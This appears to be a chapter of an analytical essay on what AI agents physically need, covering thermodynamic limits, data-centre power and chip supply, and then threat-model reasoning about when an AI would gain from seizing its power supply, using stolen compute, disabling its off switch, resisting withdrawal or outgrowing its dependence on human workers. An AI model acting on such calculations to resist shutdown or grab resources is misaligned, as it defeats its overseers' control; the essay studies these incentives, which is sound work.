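The inequality for learning goes back to Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, who analysed a single model neuron. The neuron receives patterns of signals from $N$ other neurons and has to learn, for each of $P$ fixed patterns, whether it should fire. The correct answers are random, so it can only memorise them. It does so by adjusting the strengths of its $N$ connections, which thermal noise constantly disturbs. In units where Boltzmann's constant and the temperature both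 equal one, Goldt and Seifert proved that

$$I_1 + I_2 + \dots + I_P \;\le\; (\Delta S_1 + Q_1) + \dots + (\Delta S_N + Q_N).$$

On the left, $I_p$ is how much the neuron's answer to pattern $p$ reveals about the correct answer. On the right, $\Delta S_n$ is the change in entropy of connection strength $n$, and $Q_n$ is the heat it gives off. The left side divided by the right is the efficiency of learning, which can never exceed one.

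Goldt and Seifert calculated the efficiency of Hebbian learning, the rule that connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together. With one connection and one pattern, slow learning reduces the heat to zero, while a sudden change releases the most. In a large network, the efficiency stays below one even in the slow limit, because Hebbian learning does not use all the information in the examples. Goldt and Seifert's second paper, *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks* (2017), extended the bound to a network that learns a rule from a teacher's examples and must apply it to new cases.

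Takahashi and Hayashi restate the result for a learner with internal state $W$ that receives data $X$:

$$I(W^{\text{post}}; X \mid W^{\text{pre}}) \;\le\; \frac{\Delta S + Q/T}{k_B\ln 2}.$$

The next step in the argument comes from information theory. A learner that knows its environment only through data cannot learn more about the environment than it has taken in from the data. The energy budget therefore limits what the learner can know about its environment as well as how much of the data it can remember. The restated inequality assumes that the learner and the data never change at the same instant and that the learner exchanges heat with surroundings at a single temperature. The original proof also does not cover learning algorithms that use feedback.

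Tkachenko's results for learning support the same conclusion. Slowing down can reduce the energy the spring-like network needs for its answers to zero, but setting each parameter takes at least a few $k_BT$ at any speed. For a model with 671 billion parameters, one $k_BT$ per parameter adds up to about $3\times10^{-9}$ joules. Tkachenko estimates that training such a model on today's hardware takes about a tenth of a joule per token (a word or piece of a word), which comes to more than $10^{12}$ joules over 15 trillion tokens. His minimum is for an idealised network without the attention mechanism of present language models, and it excludes the energy needed to hold the parameters in place afterwards.

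Takahashi and Hayashi also calculate an efficiency for real models by comparing two sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released language models trained on the same text. Training the larger one took about $4.4\times10^9$ joules more, and it could compress a test set of a billion tokens by an extra $4.5\times10^8$ bits. The gain was therefore about 0.1 bits per joule, against a Landauer limit of $3.5\times10^{20}$. This figure depends on the length of the test set, and doubling the length would double it, but no reasonable test set would bring it near the limit.

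### Acting, sensing and steering

Physical action has its own minimum energy requirement, which depends on the goal. Moving a chess piece between squares requires none in principle, because a perfect machine could recover the energy used to lift the piece when it put it down. Raising a one-tonne load by ten metres and leaving it there takes at least about 98,000 joules, whatever crane is used. Putting one kilogram into a low orbit takes at least 30 million joules. For goals like lifting loads or reaching orbit, the physical work can take far more energy than the minimum for thinking.

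An agent can also draw free energy from its surroundings, and Fiderer and colleagues ask how much. In their model an agent with a finite memory exchanges symbols with an environment. In each round it receives a percept $S_t$, updates its memory $M_t$ and sends back an action, and the environment's reply may depend on what the agent has done. Each symbol is the state of a small physical system, so a machine can extract work by turning a predictable symbol into a random one. The most work the agent can obtain per round, in units of $k_BT\ln 2$, is the long-run average of

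$$H(A_t \mid M_t) - H(S_t \mid M_t).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the agent's action given its memory, and the second is the uncertainty about the percept that follows. The *work capacity* of an environment is the highest average that any agent could reach there. It is zero if the environment only returns what the agent sent, so an agent there has to rely on its reserves.

If an agent's actions don't affect its environment, the most efficient agent predicts its percepts as well as it can and acts at random. Fiderer and colleagues prove that this strategy is not always the most efficient when actions do affect the environment. In their simplest example, action 0 always leads to percept 0, while action 1 leads to percept 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best way to predict the percept is to remember the action, but an agent that does so gains no work. The most efficient agent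 chooses action 0 about 71 percent of the time and then forgets what it chose. It gains 0.27 units of work per round, which is less than $10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature.

These agents aim only to extract work, and Fiderer and colleagues leave agents with other goals to future research. Their theorem does show that thermodynamics doesn't always favour the best-informed agent. In the model, the environment supplies the work that the agents extract.

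In *Nonequilibrium energetics of sensing and actuation by a smart active particle*, Cocconi, Mahault and Piro (2026) separately calculate how much energy a particle that behaves somewhat like a robot dissipates in moving, steering and sensing. The particle moves across a surface at constant speed while random motion knocks it about. An internal sensor tracks the direction it should go, such as towards a light, and the particle turns to follow the sensor.

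The energy used for movement depends only on speed and noise. When the sensor reacts fast, sensing uses energy at a rate exactly equal to the rate at which information flows into the sensor, in matching units. Sensing still uses energy when the steering is too weak to have any effect, as long as the sensor has some accuracy. The closer the particle has to stay to a point, the higher the minimum energy use for steering and sensing. When steering is weak, halving the typical distance from the target doubles this minimum. The best division of energy gives similar amounts to steering and sensing.

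Cocconi and colleagues found a similar trade-off when the particle had to follow a path, and it weakened as larger errors were allowed. The results come from one simplified model with a particular sensing mechanism, so they do not establish how much energy perception requires in general. They apply to very small machines, where thermal noise is strong. For a robot arm, movement usually takes far more energy than thermodynamics requires for sensing.

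### Limits on speed, distance and heat

Physics also limits how fast a machine can compute. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a quantum system with average energy $E$ above its lowest possible energy needs a time of at least

$$t \ge \frac{h}{4E}$$

to change into a fully distinguishable state, where $h$ is Planck's constant. Over a long sequence of such states the maximum rate is $2E/h$, or about $3\times10^{33}$ changes per second for each joule. The machine has to contain this energy while it runs, but it doesn't use it up. Dividing the energy among many processors that work in parallel leaves the total rate the same, as *Computational capacity of the universe* explains.

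*Ultimate physical limits to computation* applies the bound to an imaginary one-kilogram laptop that puts all of its mass-energy into computing, and arrives at $5.4\times10^{50}$ operations per second. No practical design comes close. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) showed that energy alone does not strictly limit the speed of computation. He constructed quantum systems that carry out any number of logic operations while passing through only a few fully distinguishable states, so the number of operations per second for a given energy grows with the length of the computation. Ruling this out requires also assuming limits on how densely a machine can store information and how fast signals can travel.

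Signals cannot travel faster than light, so two parts of a machine a distance $L$ apart need at least $L/c$ seconds to communicate. Light travels only ten centimetres in one cycle of a 3-gigahertz processor. A signal takes up to about a billionth of a second to cross the one-litre laptop, and each of the laptop's bits could flip some ten billion times in that time, so its parts would have to work mostly on their own. Adding hardware increases the total amount of computing, but it can't make distant parts respond to each other sooner.

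The heat from computing also has to leave. A machine that can get rid of $P$ watts at temperature $T$ can erase at most

$$\frac{P}{k_BT\ln 2}$$

bits per second, and *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* notes that a machine which exceeds its capacity to shed heat will fail. The formula suggests running the machine cold, since erasing a bit at 3 kelvin costs a hundredth of what it does at 300. In a warm room this gains nothing. An ideal refrigerator that moves heat $Q$ from temperature $T_c$ to a room at $T_h$ needs work of

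$$Q\left(\frac{T_h}{T_c}-1\right).$$

Adding this to the energy needed for erasure brings the total back to $k_BT_h\ln 2$ per bit, the same as at room temperature.

Cold surroundings such as deep space reduce the energy needed to erase a bit. But a machine in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiation, and the power that a surface radiates falls with the fourth power of its temperature. Cooling a radiator from 300 to 30 kelvin cuts the energy per erasure tenfold, but it also cuts the number of erasures per second that the radiator can support a thousandfold. An agent that can afford to compute slowly might accept that, but maintaining the original rate would require a radiator a thousand times larger.

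### The gap between the minimum and actual use

Tkachenko's estimates for a language model with 65 billion parameters show that these limits account for little of today's energy consumption. The last column of the table converts each estimate into the number of tokens the model could produce on one AA battery, which holds about 10,000 joules.

| How the model runs | Energy per token | Tokens from one AA battery |
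|---|---|---|
| Present hardware | About 1 joule | 10 thousand |
| Digital hardware at Landauer's bound | $10^{-8}$ joules | 1 trillion |
| Ideal physical network at full speed | $10^{-14}$ joules | $10^{18}$ |
| Ideal physical network, arbitrarily slow | Approaches 0 | No fixed limit |

These are estimates to the nearest power of ten, and the last two rows describe a machine that nobody has built. Real hardware also needs energy for control, error correction and moving data. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, puts the gap between present AI and the thermodynamic limit at a factor of a billion and describes closing it as an engineering problem.

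Engineers are rapidly reducing the energy computers use per unit of work, and neither Landauer's bound, which has stayed the same, nor any other physical limit yet requires them to stop. In August 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA reported that its Vera Rubin systems did up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation when running AI agents, according to Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA says Vera Rubin boosts AI throughput per megawatt*. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that the previous generation had itself gained up to 15 times over the one before, on one model. Both figures are NVIDIA's best cases and include software improvements.

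An agent that keeps learning and acting in a changing world therefore needs some free energy, but the laws of physics don't require the amount to be large. The amount of electricity data centres now use depends on current chips and on how much work people give them. Thermodynamics would allow an agent that only had to think to run on a battery or a small solar panel. It would want a power station only because of its hardware, the physical work its goal involves, or what it could gain from having more than the minimum.

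## Compute and infrastructure: requirements set by technology and supply

Today's largest AI models run in data centers that draw as much electricity as a city. Current technology sets this requirement, and better machines could reduce it, but for now nobody can run such a model without power stations, chip factories and repair crews.

### What one hour of operation uses

Renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips for an hour cost $7.19 in November 2026, according to a price index quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rent has to cover electricity, cooling, networking and staff as well as the chip, and a large model needs several chips at once.

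The largest AI data centre that month was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that the computing hardware there can draw about 1,037 megawatts. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. With cooling, New Carlisle would need around 1,240 megawatts at its peak, based on the ratio of total power to hardware power that Epoch AI normally assumes for Amazon's sites. A site like this can run many jobs at once, so one copy of a model needs far less power. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

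Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity worldwide in 2025, an average of about 55,000 megawatts, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA expects them to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3 percent of the world's electricity. Consumption by data centres built for AI grew by half in 2025, even though the energy needed for a given AI task was falling at least tenfold a year. People were giving AI harder tasks, and a request to an AI agent or a video generator can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

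The electricity supply also has to be steady. An AI data centre's demand can repeatedly swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, so operators are installing batteries to smooth it. By 2027, one server cabinet the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. The cooling system has to remove nearly all of that power as heat.

Hardware in large training clusters also fails often. Training a large model takes tens of thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most AI calculations, working in sync. If a cluster has 100,000 links between its processors and its network switches, and each link lasts five years (43,800 hours) on average, a link will fail somewhere in the cluster about every 26 minutes. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on software for such networks, cites an estimate of less than half an hour.

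Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a recurring training job with about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Hardware faults, most often in memory, caused 78 percent of them. At 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job took up to 10 of those minutes, which could leave only 8 for training, or 44 percent of the time. They raised this share to 80 percent by dividing the cluster into groups and restarting only the group with the fault while the others kept training.

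ByteDance kept a run on 9,600 GPUs productive 97 percent of the time for three months, even though its software detected 38,236 explicit failures in that period, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Software can therefore keep a run going through many faults, as long as spare machines are available and someone eventually repairs the broken ones.

Some faults need people sooner. In 37 of the interruptions at Meta, a machine had produced wrong numbers, in some cases without reporting any error. Engineers traced these to seven servers, in investigations that took several hours to several days. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports IBM's finding that 2 to 5 percent of its hardware failed each month and that many failures required repair by the vendor. If every such failure were permanent and nobody repaired anything, 54 to 78 percent of the machines would still work after a year, and 5 to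 30 percent after five years.

### Where the chips come from

An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the calculating, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic production. TSMC also joins the dies to the memory, a step called packaging. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory. The finished chip ships about sixteen weeks after the die is made.

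To make its dies, TSMC needs machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is their only supplier, as Tom's Hardware reported. ASML had over 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

The component that most limits AI chip production changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory became the main constraint after TSMC expanded its packaging capacity. The four largest American designers of AI chips used nearly all the high-bandwidth memory made in the second half of 2025, but only about 11 percent of the advanced logic made in 2024 and 2025. They could get more logic by outbidding phone and laptop makers, but there was hardly anyone left to outbid for memory, so they had to wait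 for new factories. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to continue through 2027, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

Extra spending is also slow to increase the power supply. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts delays, measured in years, for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines, as well as for memory and chip packaging.

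None of these factories has to be operating while a model runs. If ASML closed today, the models now running would keep running, and the loss would appear over years as old chips failed. A power cut would stop the same models as soon as the backup supply ran out. What an agent needs from this supply chain therefore depends on how long its goal takes. For example, an agent that wants a button held down until Friday does not need chips made next year.

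### How losing compute slows a laboratory

In November 2026 the United States government restricted Chinese companies' access to a large stock of AI chips in other countries. These companies cannot freely import Nvidia's best processors, but they had been renting time on them abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains the rule, which took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner starts using them to serve such customers above the limit. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence.

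"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, less than 1% of a cluster of 100,000.

Moonshot, the Beijing laboratory that makes the Kimi models, is especially exposed to US chip curbs because it rents its computing power and prioritizes overseas providers (Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*). It normally releases a major model every six months. The Business Times reported that, according to people familiar with the company, Moonshot expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This could happen without any change in its researchers' skill or its plans.

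This is a company's own forecast, passed on by unnamed people a week after the rule began, so the actual delay could differ. Chinese laboratories also face obstacles other than compute. Moonshot's rival Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source blamed part of the delay on American companies' defences against distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a smaller model, built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If that is right, better design can make up for some missing compute. More compute would still be worth having, since the same design would presumably run on a bigger cluster too.

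### Access and control

Moonshot had *access* to its rented chips, meaning that somebody supplied them, but it never had *control*, the ability to decide whether the supply continues. The American government has a good deal of control over those chips, although it neither owns nor uses them.

An AI program is usually in Moonshot's position. It has electricity and processors, and its operator can take them away. From this, some people conclude that a capable agent would try to seize its own supply, but that takes a further step. Let $V(r)$ be how much value, by its own goal, an agent can achieve with resources $r$, and let failure be worth zero. Let $s$ be the probability that the present supply lasts as long as the agent needs it, and $c$ what the agent gives up to pay for it. Write $s'$, $r'$ and $c'$ for the same quantities if the agent tries to take control. It gains from trying only if

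$$s'\,V(r') - c' \;>\; s\,V(r) - c.$$

If the present supply is certain, free and large enough that more would not help, then $s = 1$, $c = 0$ and $V(r)$ is at its maximum, so the left side cannot exceed the right. A program that already has power therefore has a reason to seize the grid only if its supply is uncertain, costly or too small for its goal.

Even when one of these conditions holds, control may not be worthwhile. Companies that build data centres face the same choice, and they can act on it openly. Grid connections in the United States are slow, so some developers plan to generate their own electricity from gas. According to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), developers of the largest proposed AI campuses intend to build and run power systems that are entirely off the grid. But a site with its own generators needs spare capacity to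 cover breakdowns and peaks in demand. The IEA calculates that such a site needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand, so a 1,000-megawatt data centre would need 1,300 to 1,700 megawatts. Operators still prefer a grid connection for most data centres.

The conditions give different answers for different AI systems.

| System | Is supply uncertain? | Is it costly to the agent? | Is it too small? |
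|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answering one question | Barely | No, the operator pays | Only for very hard questions |
| Agent on a month-long task with a budget | A little | Yes | Possibly |
| System its operators may withdraw | Yes | Depends on the task | Depends on the task |

A hosted chatbot that cares only about answering the present question well will finish within minutes, and the chance of a power cut in that time is negligible. It might do better with more computing time than its operator allows, but taking over a power station would take far longer than answering the question. A chatbot that cared about all its future conversations, however, would need its power supply to last for years.

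The month-long agent faces more risk, though less than the failure figures for giant clusters suggest. At Meta's rate, a single server would be interrupted about once in 435 days, so the chance of an interruption during a 30-day task is about 7 percent, and an agent that saves its work regularly would lose little. Its budget matters more, since renting eight B300 chips for the month costs about $41,000 at November's price. An agent that has to pay this bill has reason to use less computing time, ask for a larger budget or earn money. It might also have reason to use someone else's computing power without permission, if its goal doesn't rule that out and it expects to get away with it. A stolen account would be more useful to it than a captured power station because the account would give it access to chips.

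Backups don't protect a system whose operators may decide to withdraw it. The uncertainty comes from a person's choice, as it does for Omohundro's chess robot when someone could unplug it, and control over the supply would remove that uncertainty. But the inequality does not settle even this case. If the operators would notice an attempt to take control and respond by switching the system off, $s'$ is lower than $s$, and the attempt makes the supply less secure. Staying useful might protect the system better. The system also loses nothing by being withdrawn if its goal doesn't need it afterwards.

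### An AI that needs people

Keeping a data centre running takes much more than control of the building. If an AI locked the staff out of New Carlisle, it would have nobody to replace failed parts. If it also took over the power station, it would need the people who run the station, and they need food, housing and wages that buy something. The data centre therefore depends on a large part of the economy.

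This gives an AI that depends on human labour a reason to keep people alive and working, whether or not it cares about them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, writes in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, that AIs would have to be able to manage without people before killing everyone, because otherwise "they would be taking themselves down with us".

How reassuring this is depends partly on the AI's goal. A goal that takes decades requires new chips and a working economy. An AI could perhaps achieve a six-month goal with existing hardware, most of which would still work if IBM's failure rates are typical and the power stayed on. An AI might also misjudge how much it needs people, and that mistake would be fatal to both.

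In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss how many people an AI would need. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might keep an AI civilisation going with the help of only thousands of humans. Lee thinks it would probably take tens of millions, and he points to mining, logging, and crawling through narrow spaces to connect fibre-optic cables. A robot might do 99 percent of such a job, but a person has to be on site for the rest, so a mine in Chile needs people in Chile. Even Lee's number is under 1 percent of the people now alive, so an AI's need for workers would not by itself protect everybody else.

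An AI's dependence on human workers doesn't protect their freedom either, since slaveholders also depended on the people they enslaved. Lee can imagine an AI making all the important decisions while people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra likewise thinks AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on humans for important physical tasks. The argument from dependence supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that as long as an AI needs human work and knows it does, killing all the people who do that work would defeat its own purposes.

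### Closure

The usual reply is that AI's dependence on people is temporary. It ends when machines can maintain and rebuild everything they run on, and the AI then loses this reason to keep people working. Cotra calls AIs at this stage a *self-sufficient AI population*. They meet her test if, were every human to drop dead, they and their chips, factories and robots would still be able to make more copies of themselves indefinitely.

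In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to build a copy of itself. It needs a constructor that can build whatever a written description specifies, a device that copies descriptions, and a controller that runs the two in order. Given a description of all three components, the machine builds a second set and passes on a copy of the description, so the new machine can do the same. In his first version, the machine picked up ready-made parts from its surroundings, and he left open where those parts would come from.

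NASA took up that problem in 1980, in a summer study of a factory on the Moon that would build more factories out of lunar soil. The study used the term *closure* for a system's ability to supply its own needs. As a number, closure is the share of its own parts that a system can make:

$$C = \frac{\text{parts the system can make}}{\text{all the parts it needs}}.$$

If we measure closure $C$ by mass, a factory of mass $m$ needs imports of $(1-C)\,m$ for each copy it makes of itself. A 100-tonne factory with 96 percent closure needs 4 tonnes from outside per copy. A space agency could save a lot of money by making the heavy parts on the Moon and sending up the light ones, but the factory would still depend on imports. If the imported 4 tonnes include the control chips and shipments stop, the factory can build no more working copies, and it runs only until its own chips fail.

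A high closure percentage can therefore be misleading for AI. Robots that could produce all of a data centre's concrete, steel and copper would have closure close to 100 percent by mass, but the data centre would still depend on TSMC and ASML for its chips. A self-sufficient system needs full closure, a stockpile that lasts as long as its goal, or a new design that doesn't need the parts it cannot make. For instance, older and simpler chips would do less work per joule but might be much easier to manufacture without people.

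NASA's study also applied the idea to energy and to information, since a factory needs enough power and the knowledge to carry out every step. Lee's objection to Cotra is largely about information. He asks how long it would take to restart the world's chip factories if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. It could quite possibly take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial motive to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee is unsure about the motive, since he suspects that most routine work in chip factories is already automated and that people are there to deal with breakdowns.

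### How fast machines could expand

With full closure, growth no longer depends on imports, and each new factory can help build the next. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of the research group Forethought expect three phases: AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce without human labour, and finally machines build things atom by atom. People are still necessary in the first phase, however fast the economy grows. Davidson and MacAskill also consider the case for an economy that eventually doubles every week, and the limits natural resources would set.

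Energy is one such limit. A reader of *The industrial explosion*, an essay on the same subject, objected that a self-replicating factory powered by solar panels cannot double as fast as one might think. The point is easy to put into numbers. Let $\tau$ be the time a factory's panels take to generate the energy that goes into building another factory with its panels. If the factories spend all their energy on building more, their number grows at a rate of $1/\tau$ and doubles in

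$$\tau \ln 2 \approx 0.69\,\tau.$$

If $\tau$ is one year, the number doubles about every eight months. Doubling every week would require $\tau$ to be about ten days. Burning stored fuel could speed up growth for a while, and much better panels could do so permanently, but an industry that runs on sunlight must wait for its panels to produce as much energy as it took to make them.

### How close this is

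Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance of one within twenty years below 10 percent. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. They agree about most of what the machines would have to do, including keeping the power on, mining quartz and turning it into chips, but differ mainly on robots.

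When Cotra and Lee spoke, factories were already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, though Cotra agreed that the robots were not very useful yet. She thinks they mainly lack intelligence, which is improving quickly. If she is right, the robots already built would become useful as soon as better software arrived. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. Human bodies can also heal cuts and work for decades, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week would spend much of its time being repaired.

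Lee's other evidence comes from simpler machines. Six years before the conversation, he had watched small wheeled robots deliver lunches at a university near Washington, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere. His second example is self-driving cars, which took many years to go from handling 99 percent of situations to handling nearly all of them. Both products had to make money while sharing streets with the public. Robots in a closed chip factory would have an easier environment and, given the demand for chips, probably a richer customer.

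Recent research still leaves difficult maintenance work to people. *Toward Agentic Optical Networks* (2026) proposes AI agents to manage fibre-optic networks, but says technicians currently travel to mend fibres and replace modules. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers data centres in space, where permanent staff would need 60 to 130 tonnes of equipment, plus 10 to 30 tonnes of supplies each year. The study assigns all routine maintenance to robots and other automatic systems, even where people live on site. Humans might be worth the expense for damaged robots, bent connectors, leaks of unclear origin and unforeseen failures.

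In the same study, hardware is available 97.53 percent of the time with a repair delay of 90 days, and 99.973 percent with a delay of one day. These figures apply to equipment that fails once in ten years. Equipment that fails once a month would be broken most of the time if each repair took 90 days. Making machines more reliable therefore lets them run much longer without people, even if no robot can repair them.

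Cotra expects the change from dependence to self-sufficiency to be hard to date. For a time, AI may do most of the research and robots most of the work, while people still do scattered tasks that might or might not be replaceable. The AI systems could be just as unsure whether they still needed people. They could test a power station or a chip factory without people, but the only complete test would be to run the whole supply chain that way for years. Until then, an AI with a long-term goal would risk that goal by getting rid of the people who knew how to fix things.

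## Survival: when a goal needs its agent to continue

Power, chips and repairs help an agent only while it is running. Russell (2017), a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the same argument as Omohundro on a lecture slide: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." He had earlier argued in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* that a robot instructed only to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch.

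The Alignment Forum's wiki entry on Stuart Russell's remark that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead applies it only to agents that understand their situation, and only where nobody has taken measures to stop them from resisting shutdown. Somebody has to carry the cup, but a second robot could do it, and once the cup is on the desk, the errand needs no robot at all. Russell's remark could therefore mean three things: that some process must keep working on the goal, that this particular agent must do so, or that the agent must last beyond the goal's completion.

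In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers goals that require a particular agent to keep operating, with the same objective, for some period. Shutting the agent down before that period ends lowers the goal's attainment "by entailment", just as taking bread out of the oven halfway through stops it from baking. Clark grants that this claim is nearly true by definition, given its conditions. It doesn't cover goals that an agent can delegate or achieve by starting an irreversible process that no longer needs it. It also doesn't establish a general tendency to survive. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow looked for such a tendency among randomly chosen desires and did not find it.

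### What staying on is worth

Let $p_{\text{run}}$ be the chance of success if the agent keeps running, $p_{\text{stop}}$ the chance if it stops now, and $W$ the worth of success by the agent's own goal, with failure worth zero. The value of surviving is then

$$(p_{\text{run}} - p_{\text{stop}})\,W.$$

Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 100 units to the robot.

| Case | $p_{\text{run}}$ | $p_{\text{stop}}$ | Value of surviving |
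|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute, coffee still in the kitchen | 0.90 | 0 | 90 |
| Reliable copy ready to take over | 0.90 | 0.88 | 2 |
| Coffee already delivered | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a copy standing by, the goal still needs a working robot, but it hardly matters which one.

Survival is worth zero after a finished task only if the robot knows it has finished. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the cup went to the wrong desk, and that the robot would fix half of such mistakes if it kept running. Surviving is then worth 0.05 units. Almost any downside of staying on outweighs that, but a robot that ignored the downsides would have reason to stand by the desk indefinitely.

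Protecting oneself is usually worth much less than surviving. If some precaution raises the chance of staying on by $\Delta s$ and costs $c$ in the same units, it is worth taking only if

$$\Delta s\,(p_{\text{run}} - p_{\text{stop}})\,W > c.$$

If the only robot already has a 99 percent chance of an undisturbed trip, disabling its off switch gains it at most 0.9 units. Making a detour to disable the switch would be a mistake if the delay let the coffee cool and made the robot lose 2 units.

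Whether an agent has reason to survive also depends on everything it cares about. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may have several final goals, such as respecting people's wishes, so survival can serve one goal without serving the agent's goals overall. A robot that gains 100 units of value from delivering coffee but loses 500 from defying its owner has no reason to stop that owner from switching it off. The survival argument therefore needs assumptions about what an agent's goals are and how it weighs them.

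### Four hard cases

An agent's goal can be to shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier design in which every state has a negative reward except shutdown, which has a reward of zero. If each step has a reward of −1, running for ten more steps adds up to −10, so the agent heads for the off switch immediately. The paper calls such an agent fairly safe but not very useful. If the switch is some distance away, even this agent needs to keep running until it gets there.

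A robot on an errand that takes minutes would lose a lot if it were switched off, but this is unlikely to happen in such a short time. Suppose its operators switch it off at random about once in 30 days. The chance of this happening during a five-minute errand is 1 in 8,640, so removing the risk completely would gain the robot about 0.01 units. If someone is already reaching for the switch, stopping them gains the full 90 units. Russell's example is therefore strongest when the robot expects an interruption.

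An agent can also achieve its goal by sacrificing itself. For example, a bomb-disposal robot might have a 95 percent chance of setting off a bomb in an empty field by driving over it, and a 60 percent chance of defusing it and staying intact. If the robot cares only about disposing of the bomb, and values that at 100 units, choosing to defuse it changes the expected value by $(0.60-0.95)\times100$, or minus 35 units. The robot still needs to work until it reaches the bomb.

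Finally, the owner may replace the robot. If the new model has the same goal and succeeds 95 percent of the time, the old robot's survival is worth minus five units, and it has reason to help with the replacement. If the new model fetches tea instead, the old one's survival is worth 90 again. Bostrom therefore considers keeping one's final goals intact to be, in a sense, a more fundamental instrumental reason than survival.

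### What has to survive when the agent is software

A large AI model exists as a file of *weights*, the numbers learned in training. To do anything, it also needs a running process, in which chips apply the weights to some input and keep a record of the task so far. A copy may be a second file or a second process. "Survival" could refer to the weights, the process or a copy, and each matters to a goal in a different way.

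A month-long task needs a running system that has the right goal and enough memory to continue the work. Ending a process halfway through destroys whatever it has not saved, but if someone restarts the same weights with the saved notes, the goal is only delayed. Deleting one copy of the weights changes nothing if someone else runs another copy. Weights that nobody runs could last on a disk for centuries without advancing the task.

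Bostrom expects that agents able to switch bodies or duplicate themselves exactly may have little instrumental reason to preserve a particular implementation. A population of them might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. He suggests it might be better to tell them apart by their final values than by body, personality or memory. Continuity of goals would be a key part of their survival.

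Copies give less protection when they tend to fail together. Two copies that each have an independent 10 percent chance of failing will both fail 1 percent of the time. If the 10 percent risk comes entirely from one operator decision that would stop both, the chance of losing both is 10 percent. An AI with many copies may therefore have almost no reason to protect any single copy but still have a strong reason to prevent the withdrawal of the whole model.

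### Systems that maintain themselves

The coffee robot needs to stay on to complete the errand its designer gave it, whereas a bacterium has no assigned errand. A bacterium's organisation consists of taking in food and rebuilding its own parts, and it soon ceases to exist when this activity stops. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, follow a tradition that calls such systems autonomous agents and treats self-maintenance as a goal that comes from the system itself.

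They measure how well a system maintains itself by its *viability*, which they define as its negative entropy after some time $\tau$:

$$V = \sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the system is then in state $x$. A system certain to be in one state has a viability of zero, the maximum. If it is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 states, its viability is minus ten bits.

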